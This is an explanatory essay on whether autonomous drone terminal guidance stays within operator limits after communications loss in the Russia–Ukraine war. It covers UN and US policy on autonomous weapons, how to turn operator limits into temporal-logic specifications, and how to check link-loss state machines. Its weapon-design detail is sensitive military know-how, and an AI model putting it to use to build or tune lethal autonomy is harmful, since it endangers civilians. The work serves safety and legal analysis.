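# Verifying that autonomous terminal guidance stays within operator limits after communications loss

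## Weapons that complete an attack without a radio link

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon in the last part of its flight, from the moment it finds or holds its target until impact. On a simple attack drone, a pilot does this by radio. The pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera, often through goggles (hence "first-person-view" or FPV drone), and flies the drone into the target. Onboard software can do the same job by finding the target in each new camera image and correcting the course towards it. A weapon with such software can finish its attack during communications loss, the state in which the operator can neither see images from the weapon nor send it a command.

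Before that point, the operator can set limits on which target the weapon attacks, in what area, until what time, and how many times, as well as when it must abort. The safety question is whether the weapon keeps to those limits after the operator loses contact, and how anyone could know that before launch.

### How the link goes

Jamming, in which a transmitter drowns the control signal in noise, is the best-known cause of a lost link. Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Satellite links can also be jammed. Euromaidan Press (2026) described a Russian system, the Volna Kupol Garant, that could jam Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over 20 square kilometres. A drone controlled through Starlink would lose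 contact with its operator in that area.

Terrain can also break the radio link. Radio control of a low-flying drone needs a fairly clear line between the antennas, and a pilot who descends on a vehicle behind a ridge loses that line just before impact. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, listed terrain alongside jamming as a reason operators lose control. The attack manoeuvre itself can break the link too. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, and UNIAN, summarising a Business Insider article, reported that a steep dive sometimes turns the antenna away from the satellite.

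Communications can also be lost for reasons unrelated to the battlefield. SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, soon judged that the block was hampering Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines. Forces News reported that a separate network outage cut off Ukrainian frontline drone units for more than two hours.

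Some weapons are deliberately built without a radio link. If a drone has no control link, an enemy can't jam it or use it to locate the operator.

These causes differ in how long the weapon flies alone, which matters a good deal for safety. RBC-Ukraine reports that one Ukrainian guidance module covers the last 400 to 500 metres of flight, which takes 14 to 18 seconds at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour. Little changes around a target in that time, though a bus can still pull up beside a tank. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worried about a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, because an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. At the same speed that flight takes two hours, long enough for a street to fill with people.

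### Who chose the target

For checking limits, the main difference between these weapons is how much a human had decided by the time the link was lost. News reports tend to obscure this difference by calling them all "AI drones".

With target lock, a human marks one object on the screen and the software tracks it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian drone that works this way, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The pilot first flies by hand through several losses of signal. At 56 seconds, a menu shows that the system is awaiting confirmation of a target. At 1:02 the drone locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the pilot gives no further input. The pilot has therefore chosen both the object and the moment of attack after seeing the object through the drone's camera,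 and the software has to keep tracking that object and reach it. If the link fails before the pilot marks a target, the software has nothing to lock on to and the attack may fail.

With onboard target selection, the human chooses an area and a description, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon itself picks an object that fits. UNN's expert said that the operator guides the drone to the area where the target should be, and if contact then breaks, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst whom UNN also interviewed, said that the software compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator would. The operator may never see the object the drone strikes. The software determines whether the drone strikes anything, which object it strikes and when.

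When a weapon flies without a link from launch, no one can mark, confirm or call off its attack after take-off. A human may have chosen a fixed place on the map beforehand. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russian Geran long-range drones can now navigate to a target by matching the ground below against stored images. A weapon of that sort can strike a chosen point without recognising any object there. Alternatively, the human may have sent the drone to an area and left its software to choose the object, as in the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia that killed three people. Weapons used in this second way leave the human with the fewest decisions of any described here.

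The usual legal definitions distinguish target lock from onboard target selection. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and applies force to a target without human intervention, and adds that the user then does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The test in the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is nearly the same. A target lock that works falls outside both definitions, since a human selected the target. A lock that slips to a neighbouring vehicle is harder to classify, because the weapon hits an object that no human chose even though nobody meant the software to select anything.

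In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) divide weapons with "last mile" autonomy into those that make the final selection within parameters humans have set and those that carry autonomy as a fail-safe in case the link breaks. They expect that many of the second kind will not properly be "autonomous" weapons. That seems right for target lock, but a fail-safe can also include onboard target selection, so knowing why the software was installed is not enough to classify it. Ukraine said that in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and had warheads that activated automatically when they detected a target.

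A drone with target lock and a drone that picks its own target can look identical. Hindustan Times pointed out that the two can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. Official descriptions can also be ambiguous. According to UNIAN, Ukraine's defence ministry praised the LITAVR drone for a system that "identifies" the target and guides itself to impact while the operator controls only the speed, which could describe either function.

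### Homing before machine learning

Weapons have picked their own targets, in a narrow sense, since the Second World War. In 1943 Germany and the United States both introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when and in which direction to fire, and the torpedo headed for the loudest source in range. German submarine crews had orders to dive or fall silent after firing, because the loudest source might be their own boat. Later anti-ship missiles fly to a point the crew has set, then switch on a radar and search a preset area for a ship. The Israeli Harpy munition circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the radar.

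Wood and colleagues group the Harpy with the American Shrike anti-radar missile, the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the LRASM, a long-range missile that can select one ship from a group, and conclude that autonomous selection is not new. The precedent is real but limited, because the torpedo and the Harpy respond to a crude physical signal and avoided the wrong objects largely because operators chose where and when to use them. Few things on land emit like an air-defence radar, and a navy could fire homing torpedoes where it expected no friendly ships.

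Newer weapons recognize targets using descriptions learned from images, and checking such a description is different from checking a threshold on a radar signal. Wood and colleagues cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker, Hanwha Aerospace, has equipped it with an algorithm that can capture fixed targets without the operator in an emergency. The algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make less than ten hours of video. That comparison somewhat understates the training data, because carefully chosen stills carry more information than consecutive video frames, and Wood and colleagues concede that the developers probably did choose them carefully.

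### Use in Ukraine and Russia

Target lock went from rare to routine in about two years. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, as Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported. That September the drone maker Vyriy and the software company The Fourth Law announced mass production of an FPV drone with terminal guidance as standard equipment, according to Litnarovych. In October 2026 Hindustan Times described target lock as something both armies use routinely.

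The share of attacks that use autonomous terminal guidance is not public. In a September 2026 announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number. It also counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets. Use of the main rival technology, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed, has also grown. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. While the cable is intact, the operator can see the target until the end and turn the drone away. However, a cut cable disables the drone, and Euromaidan Press noted that drones with target lock can carry heavier loads. Designers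 and buyers choose whether a weapon continues without its operator, and some interceptors, such as the Blaze from the Latvian firm Origin Robotics, instead destroy themselves if the link breaks.

People who use target lock like it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, called it very useful because operators so often lose the signal just before the hit. A soldier who took part in trials of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module said it could track a moving target from 400 metres. RBC-Ukraine cites test data in which the first ten launches all hit.

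Most figures for how much terminal guidance helps come from people with a commercial interest in it. The Fourth Law's chief executive claimed in 2025 that the company's module made strikes two to four times as effective. The company now claims two to five times, and says each module costs $150 or more and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. CSIS reported that the share of successful engagements rose from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, based on interviews with officials and manufacturers. It summarised this as a three- to fourfold gain, which fits only the upper end of the starting range; from 10% the gain would be at least sevenfold. Some improvement is easy to believe, because jamming defeats so many hand-flown drones.

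These figures count hits, so they don't show whether a drone stayed within operator limits. A drone that struck the wrong lorry would lower the success rate by as much as one that crashed in a field, even though hitting the lorry could kill the people inside. The published criteria for the ministry's September trial also included no object that the drone had to avoid. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, in two of at most three attempts. Six companies passed and were recommended for procurement.

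Onboard target selection is less common, or at least less documented. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade as saying that AI on their Bumblebee drones helps to pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and follow it to impact, with or without a pilot. UNN reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, had announced a "mother" drone that releases two FPV drones able to find and hit targets autonomously. He was a minister describing a national product, and his claim came without test results. On the Russian side, Ukrainian intelligence has reported AI computers in the V2U drone, a variant of the Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. A weapon with such a computer could run recognition software, but the computer's presence doesn't show which of these functions it performed.

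Zhluktenko says that every system now fielded keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree, and the ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. Both statements are clearly true of target lock. They may also be true of onboard selection, if sending a drone into an area counts as deciding to strike whatever it finds there. These assurances are therefore of little use unless someone specifies what the human decided.

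### Specification, verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between specification, verification and validation, which a heater in a child's bedroom can illustrate. The parents want the child warm but not hot, so they write down that the heater must switch off whenever its thermometer reads 20 degrees. That sentence is a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough that anyone could check whether it held on a given night. Verification means showing that the heater meets the specification, either by warming the thermometer to 20 degrees a hundred times and checking that the current stops, or by studying the circuit and proving that it must. Validation means showing that the specification captures what the parents want. In this room the thermometer hangs next to the heater and the bed stands under the window, so the heater can pass every test while the child is cold.

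A weapon's specification must be precise enough that any given flight either meets it or violates it. "Strike only inside this square, and not after 14:00" meets that requirement. Validation checks whether the specification also captures what the operator and the law require. A drone can obey this example and still hit a market that opened in the square at noon.

An operator with a working link can pull the drone away when the "tank" on the screen turns out to be a tractor. After communications loss, nobody can correct an error in the software or the specification. All assurance then has to come from what people fixed, proved or tested before the link was lost, or from onboard checks during the flight, which engineers must also design and test in advance.

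Some limits are harder for the drone to check than others. It can use an onboard clock to check whether 14:00 has passed, and a position estimate to check whether it is near the edge of the square, unless jamming has corrupted that estimate. It cannot directly measure whether the object ahead is a tank, so a trained model estimates this from the camera image. After communications loss, no human sees the image in time to overrule the model.

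## The limits an operator can set, and how to state them so they can be checked

An operator who expects to lose the link must give every instruction beforehand. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years negotiating what those instructions should cover. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. It decides by consensus, so neither Russia nor the United States blocked any limit that stayed in its text.

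### The limits on the UN list

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Other clauses would stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings, require a way to deactivate or destroy it, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

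Target lock uses the tightest limit on targets, a single marked object, while onboard target selection usually uses the loosest, a class such as "tanks". Between these, people can specify a group they have picked out themselves, such as a particular column of vehicles. The UN group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished such a group from a class on the last day of talks, according to the UN's automatic transcript. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a formation they identified. If they supply only a class and the system decides which members to engage, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

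To use a class as a limit, engineers have to turn a word like "tank" into conditions a computer can test. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, calls the result a target profile and defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The homing torpedoes of 1943 had a profile of roughly "the loudest propeller noise". An image-recognition model's profile is any arrangement of pixels that scores above a threshold, and nobody can write that down in a form an operator could read.

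Limits on area and duration together restrict what a weapon can encounter. A drone that searches a two-kilometre square for ten minutes will encounter fewer buses than one that searches a whole district all afternoon. The states' measures set no maximum for either area or time, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A state could presumably count a perimeter around a whole province as a limit. The ICRC (2026) had already warned in a position paper of a trend towards looser constraints on where, and against what, such weapons may be used.

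A limit on the number of engagements matters when a carrier aircraft releases several smaller drones, or when several drones are sent out with the same target description. It seems unnecessary for a single drone that blows itself up on its first hit. Suppose a commander wants at most two vehicles destroyed and launches six drones that cannot communicate with each other. If each drone has a limit of one attack, all six can obey it and still make six attacks in total. The commander therefore has to divide the permitted total among the drones before launch, which here means giving four of them a limit of zero.

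The clause on mission settings protects all the other limits, because a perimeter doesn't confine the drone if the software can redraw it. The draft forbids the system to modify mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The word "significantly" is hard to apply to target lock. Tracking software may update its stored picture of the target as the drone closes in, because a lorry seen from the side at 400 metres looks quite unlike the roof of the same lorry at 20. This update is useful and happens without human intervention, but it can also move the lock to something beside the lorry if the stored picture gradually comes to show that instead. The wording doesn't make clear whether such an update is a significant change to a mission parameter or just tracking.

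Finally, under the draft, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A remote off switch cannot work after communications loss, so a weapon that finishes its attack alone needs one of the built-in mechanisms. However, the "and/or" would let a state provide only the remote switch.

### What survived to September 2026

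The list changed a good deal in nine months. The December draft restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC took to mean military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects, such as a bridge or a bus, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. By July the restriction had been removed. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it, arguing that its removal significantly undermined the rest of the text.

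The reference to the number of engagements was also removed. In den Bosch told the group, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, that he had circulated new suggestions on 11 August. When delegates debated them, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted the phrase back. The ICRC did too, because it thought the phrase gave concrete guidance about the "scale" of an operation and wasn't redundant. For anyone who has to check a weapon, the ICRC was clearly right. Software can compare a count with a maximum, but someone has to decide what to count before it can check "scale".

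On 3 September the chair introduced a further revision. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that part of the paragraph on measures now essentially followed the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. That report had called for limits on types of targets and on duration, geographical scope and scale. The chair had also settled on the word "material" throughout, because he found terms like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much better, because a programmer can test whether a setting has changed but not whether the change was material.

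The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The clause on mission settings evidently lasted to the end, since hours before the adoption Türkiye put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allowed autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised. The chair later told the treaty's preparatory committee, in a session the UN transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report specifies how people exercise control and the measures for doing so. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others weakened or cut. It does not include the limits on area, duration or self-destruction, so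 those probably survived. Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch reported that the limit on the number of engagements or the restriction to objectives by nature had been restored.

Human Rights Watch reported that the final version dropped all references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take all its measures into account in design and development as well as in use. The deletion matters especially for weapons that lose their link, because an operator can set a perimeter on a drone only if its makers built it to store one.

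Delegates also disagreed about whether limits set in advance amount to control. One proposed phrase called for people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". No operator could do this after losing communications with the weapon. Singapore objected that the phrase implied constant human control, which it considered impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. If that is right, preset limits can be a form of control, provided the weapon stays within them.

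Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC insisted that all of them were required. The dispute has no legal consequence for now, because the November 2026 conference that followed extended the talks without committing to binding rules (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### The American rule on lost communications

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 goes further, applying to design and development as well as use, as Scharre's (2023) annotated edition shows. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023, and Sari (2026) still cites that revision in a legal paper on how machines select targets.

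The 2023 directive requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with commander and operator intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. After communications loss it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

The 2012 version also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage individual targets or specific target groups that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone could continue towards the vehicle its pilot had marked, but could not switch to another if it lost the first. A developer could still seek approval for a weapon that selected its own targets when jammed,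 but had to submit it as an autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one.

The directive's definitions also depend on who selected the target, so the same weapon can change category from one flight to the next. A US statement to the UN group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives an example. A missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a specific tank, but could count as autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area without having identified one. In den Bosch explained that the UN group's characterisation depends instead on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for.

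A check against the American definitions therefore can't rely on the hardware alone. It needs a record, for each flight, of what the operator had selected when the link failed. A clear definition of "select" would also help. *Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from West Point's law-of-war center, the Lieber Institute, describes the capacity to select as the core of the definition and says its meaning has received strikingly little attention. States spent two years arguing over whether to put "identify" next to "select".

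### From an order to a specification

An order to a human pilot can leave a lot unsaid. Suppose an operator marks a lorry parked in a quarry and gives a drone this order in case the link fails: "Destroy that lorry. Stay over the quarry, finish by 14:00, and attack only once." Engineers need to turn this order into a specification to check whether a flight obeyed it.

Temporal logic is a notation for stating such limits so that they can be checked. Ordinary logic handles statements such as "the drone is over the quarry", which can be true at one moment and false at the next. Temporal logic adds terms that cover a stretch of time, chiefly "always" (at every moment from now on), "eventually" (at some moment from now on) and "until". Computer scientists use it to describe how a program must behave over an entire run. It can describe a flight in the same way, as a series of moments, each with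 a position, a time, a count of attacks so far and perhaps an impact.

Let $R$ be the permitted region, $T$ the deadline and $N$ the permitted number of attacks. The order then becomes:

1. Always: the drone's position is inside $R$.
2. Always: if there is an impact, the time is earlier than $T$.
3. Always: the number of attacks so far is at most $N$.
4. Always: if there is an impact, the struck object is the marked object.

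The second line in the list takes "Be finished by 14:00" to forbid a late strike, without requiring any strike at all. The phrase could also mean that an impact must occur before $T$. A drone that turns away because a child is standing beside the lorry would satisfy the first reading but violate the second. Both readings are fair English, and a programmer who picks the wrong one will build a drone that treats aborting as a failure.

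The other lines also require choices. If the pilot launches from outside the quarry, line 1 is false at take-off, so either $R$ must include the route or the rule must start when the drone reaches the quarry. A drone can stay inside $R$ while its fragments fly out, so the operator may want a smaller region for impacts than for flight. Line 3 needs a definition of an attack. If only impacts count, a drone could dive on three vehicles, pull up twice, and still be counted as making one attack. Counting every dive is stricter and probably closer to what the operator intended.

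The remaining limits from the UN list fit the same pattern. For self-deactivation, the line might read "always: if the time has reached $T$, the warhead is disarmed within five seconds", and for mission settings, "always: the stored values of $R$, $T$ and $N$ equal the values the operator confirmed". Software can check the settings with a checksum, a short number calculated from the stored values that will almost certainly change if any of them does. Requiring the values to be equal also removes the need for the word "significantly", at least for settings that have no reason to change in flight.

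Engineers call the four numbered lines safety properties. Each one rules something out, so a flight that breaks one does so at some first moment, and an onboard program can in principle watch for that moment approaching. Because the properties only rule things out, a drone that is never launched satisfies all four, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether the weapon is useful.

### What the drone can compute and what it must recognise

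The drone needs a clock for line 2. A cheap quartz clock drifts by perhaps a second or two a day, so a drone that stops attacking a few seconds early will meet the deadline even at the end of a long flight. For line 3, it needs a counter. The drone's software starts each dive, so it can count them exactly unless it has a bug or loses the count in a restart.

Line 1 is harder because the drone has only an estimate of its position. Suppose engineers can guarantee that the estimate is never off by more than 50 metres. If the drone keeps its estimated position at least 50 metres inside the edge of $R$, its true position must also be inside $R$. This proof depends on the 50-metre guarantee, which jamming can invalidate. Engineers can measure the error by flying the drone alongside a more accurate instrument and comparing the positions.

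Line 4 meets the definition of a specification because it is true or false of every flight, and an investigator with the wreckage or good footage could often determine which. But the drone has no instrument that detects whether a lorry is the one the operator marked. It has camera images and a program that scores how well a patch of the current image matches the marked lorry.

So the designers replace it with a rule such as "whenever there is an impact, the match score stayed above 0.9 until then". The drone can compute that, and a careful team might even prove that the drone never strikes on a lower score. But that proof wouldn't show that the drone strikes the right lorry, since two white lorries of the same model, parked side by side, may both score 0.95. The risk of a wrong match depends on how often the program gives a high score to the wrong object in particular surroundings and weather.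 That has to be estimated statistically, and there is no equivalent of the 50-metre circle for it. Confusing two lorries also means attacking the wrong people, whereas misjudging position by a metre puts the drone only a metre off.

With onboard target selection, the line becomes "the struck object is a tank", so someone also has to define "tank". A burnt-out tank, an armoured recovery vehicle on a tank chassis and an old tank on display in a village square might all fit the stored description. A human would hesitate over some of these, but after communications loss the system applies whatever definition its training examples happened to imply.

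An operator can sometimes replace a limit that requires recognising the target with one that doesn't. Because a bridge doesn't move, "strike the marked bridge" can become "strike within 10 metres of these coordinates", which the system can check using its position estimate. This works poorly for a moving vehicle. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 250 metres in 15 seconds, so the permitted area would need a radius of 250 metres to be sure of containing it. On a busy road, that area will also contain many other vehicles.

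### Lawful and unlawful flights that look the same

Even a drone that recognizes targets perfectly could strike something protected, because the laws of war protect some people and objects based on facts that can change and that a target's identity doesn't reveal. The ICRC's working paper describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. If an operator marked the bus while the soldiers were aboard, the drone would hit the marked object, but that object would be civilian again. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, which are much less likely than a bus to become civilian between launch and impact. The restriction lowers the risk but also forbids some attacks that would have been lawful.

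"Never strike someone who has surrendered" is an easy limit to write down but a hard one to program. The law protects soldiers who clearly show that they are giving up, including the crew of a tank. They may raise their hands, wave a shirt, or climb out and walk away from the vehicle. In an obvious case, everyone would agree whether a flight had complied. However, no finite list of gestures covers every surrender, and a crew climbing out of a hatch could be surrendering, fleeing or fetching ammunition. Partly for this reason, the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

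Proportionality is harder to specify. The rule forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the rest of the battle. A lorry full of bridging equipment, for example, may matter enormously before a river crossing and very little afterwards. Engineers could conceivably solve both problems with a crude table of values, and some people would find that acceptable.

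The table still wouldn't be enough to write a specification, because the rule concerns what people could reasonably expect when they decided. During the September debate, the United Kingdom made a related point about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated advantage. Two flights could match in every detail, with the same lorry, the same minute of impact and the same two passers-by killed. One commander might have watched the road for a day and had good reason to think it would be empty, while the other knew that people walked home along it at that hour. The first attack may be lawful and the second unlawful, but a specification that describes only the flight can't distinguish them.

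Engineers can add cautious substitutes, such as "do not strike if the camera shows a person within 30 metres of the target". That rule would prevent some deaths, but it would also block some lawful attacks and permit some unlawful ones, for instance when the people are indoors and the camera can't see them. Like line 4, it depends on recognition.

The computable limits help with proportionality, though only indirectly. A commander who approves an attack has judged a particular place at a particular time, and that judgement may no longer hold once circumstances change. A small region and an early deadline keep the drone close to the circumstances the commander considered. Choosing $T$ therefore means estimating how long the commander's picture of the place will stay accurate. The drone can check whether $T$ has passed, but not whether $T$ was a responsible choice. If an operator knew that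 medics were due at the quarry at 13:45 and still entered 14:00, the drone could hit the marked lorry at 13:50, with the medics beside it, without breaking any limit it was given.

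## What the weapon does when the link is lost

An operator who saw medics arrive at the quarry at 13:50 would call off the attack if the command could still reach the drone. The onboard software must therefore detect whether the drone still has an operator and determine what it does if it doesn't. Engineers call this link-loss logic. It makes so few decisions that engineers can list them all, so they can check it more thoroughly than almost any other part of the weapon.

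### Declaring the link lost

A drone can't directly detect that its radio link has failed, only that nothing is arriving. The operator's station therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each one restarts a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches a set value, called the time-out, the software treats the link as lost.

Designers choose very different time-outs. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page for a tactical drone, gives a default of 60 seconds. A procedure from the delivery company DroneUp uses five seconds, but its timer measures silence from another computer on the same aircraft. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 140 metres in five seconds and nearly 1.7 kilometres in 60. The Ukrainian guidance module described earlier flies alone for only 14 to 18 seconds. With a 60-second time-out, a drone using that module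 would hit something before its software declared the link lost, so whoever set the time-out would in effect have chosen to continue the attack, perhaps without noticing. If a drone is set to abort on loss, a very short time-out will make it abandon attacks over gaps of a second that its operator could have waited out.

The heartbeat also tests only the link from the station to the drone. A jammer near the drone can block incoming commands while the drone's video still reaches the operator, who can then see the attack but cannot stop it. If only the video fails, heartbeats keep arriving and the timer never runs out, even though the operator can no longer see what the drone is doing. Designers can prevent this by having the station stop sending heartbeats whenever it stops receiving video.

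### Which permissions remain

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says every autonomous weapon has a permission state, the set of actions its software may take without fresh human input. He argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A drone might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, keep watching a target or return to a set area.

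With target lock, the weapon is permitted to attack an object because the pilot has looked at it and marked it. That remains true after the link is lost, though the pilot's observation becomes increasingly out of date. There is no comparable basis for switching to a different object. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive ruled that out for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the sentence that did so.

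The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) accepts firing without fresh human consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. It gives launch as an example of a moment that can count as authorisation, so an operator may have consented seconds or hours before the strike.

Once the software has declared a loss, the drone can continue towards the marked target, wait, or take a fallback action such as turning away and disarming. The guide recommends moving to a predetermined "safe (or acceptable risk)" state while trying to restore the link. It defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the situation, and says that "weapons armed" is a safe state when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". A designer could therefore have the drone continue every attack and still claim to have followed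 the recommendation. The guide is more useful as an argument for having some plan for a lost link. Its examples of what can go wrong include a ground vehicle that rolls downhill into people after losing its link, and a drone that comes back armed.

According to DeltaQuad's manual, a drone's response to losing its link depends on its settings and on what it was doing at the time. The operator can choose to have it circle, fly home, land, cut its motors or ignore the loss. Flying home is the default, but a drone in the middle of a planned mission continues it, because the company expects communications to stop when the operator has turned on a "stealth switch".

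Waiting works for a drone with time and battery to spare. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, also writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines reconnaissance drones that switch to preset tasks when jamming cuts them off from their operators. Each searches listed areas for listed equipment, then flies back towards where it lost the link, and if necessary on towards its operator, until it can report what it found. In his scenario the drone never has to use its own weapon. An FPV drone 15 seconds from impact cannot wait, and if it turns away it may not have enough battery for a second approach. The wait also needs a limit. DeltaQuad warns that if an operator disables the link-loss response and then pauses the drone, a drone that loses its link will circle until contact returns or the battery runs low.

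### When the link comes back

Jammed links often drop and recover repeatedly. Oktenli warns against software that restores every permission after one good message and removes them all again at the next gap, which he calls "permission flapping". His proposed remedy is hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, might switch a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't click on and off around 20. On a weapon, the permission to attack would lapse as soon as a required condition failed, and would return only after the condition had held for some time or the operator had confirmed the attack again. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time, since a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians. He reports no trials of the proposal.

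The slow recovery should apply only to the permission to attack. The operator should be able to call off an attack as soon as the drone receives a valid message. DroneUp's aircraft keep flying home even if the connection returns, which does little harm. But under the same rule, a drone that had continued its attack would ignore an order to stop from an operator who was back in contact. Under the US guide, an unmanned system should never override a human request to regain control.

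A flickering link can also defeat a time limit. Suppose the permission to attack lasts 20 seconds after the link is lost. If every half-second of contact restarts the count, the drone could attack on a judgement several minutes old. The count should instead run from when the pilot last saw the target and confirmed the attack. The guide recommends time-stamping the data used to select a target, which would give the software a starting point for the count.

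### Searching every sequence of events

Engineers can write link-loss logic as a table of states, with the events that move the drone from one state to another. This invented drone has target lock and five states:

| State | What the drone does | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted | The pilot flies it by radio | Pilot marks an object → Locked; link fails → Waiting |
| Locked | Software steers at the object while the pilot watches | Pilot cancels → Piloted; link fails → Alone |
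| Alone | Software steers at the object without a link | Object leaves view → Waiting; link returns → Locked; time runs out → Ended |
| Waiting | Circles without attacking | Tracker picks up an object → Alone; link returns → Piloted; time runs out → Ended |
| Ended | Turns away, disarmed | Nothing |

The designers want the drone to be in the Alone state only when the pilot has marked an object and has not cancelled the mark.

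The design breaks the rule, even though each row looks reasonable. The designers added the step from Waiting to Alone for a drone that briefly loses a marked lorry behind smoke. But a drone in ordinary flight also enters Waiting if the link fails before the pilot has marked anything. If its tracker then picks up an object, the drone attacks it, although no human chose it.

Model checking is an automatic search for such sequences. The program starts from the drone's first state, tries every event that could happen there, records where each one leads, and repeats this from every new situation it reaches. Here a situation is the drone's state plus whether it holds a mark, so there are only ten. A flight could continue indefinitely, but the drone would always be in one of those ten situations, and what can happen next depends only on which one it is in. Once the program has tried every event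 from every situation it can reach, it has therefore covered every possible sequence, however long. Test flights can easily miss this error because it occurs only if the link fails in the short period before the pilot marks a target.

The engineers repair the design by allowing the step from Waiting to Alone only when the drone holds a mark, and by making cancelling erase the mark. The search now reaches eight of the ten situations. It can't reach Locked without a mark or Alone without a mark, so the rule holds.

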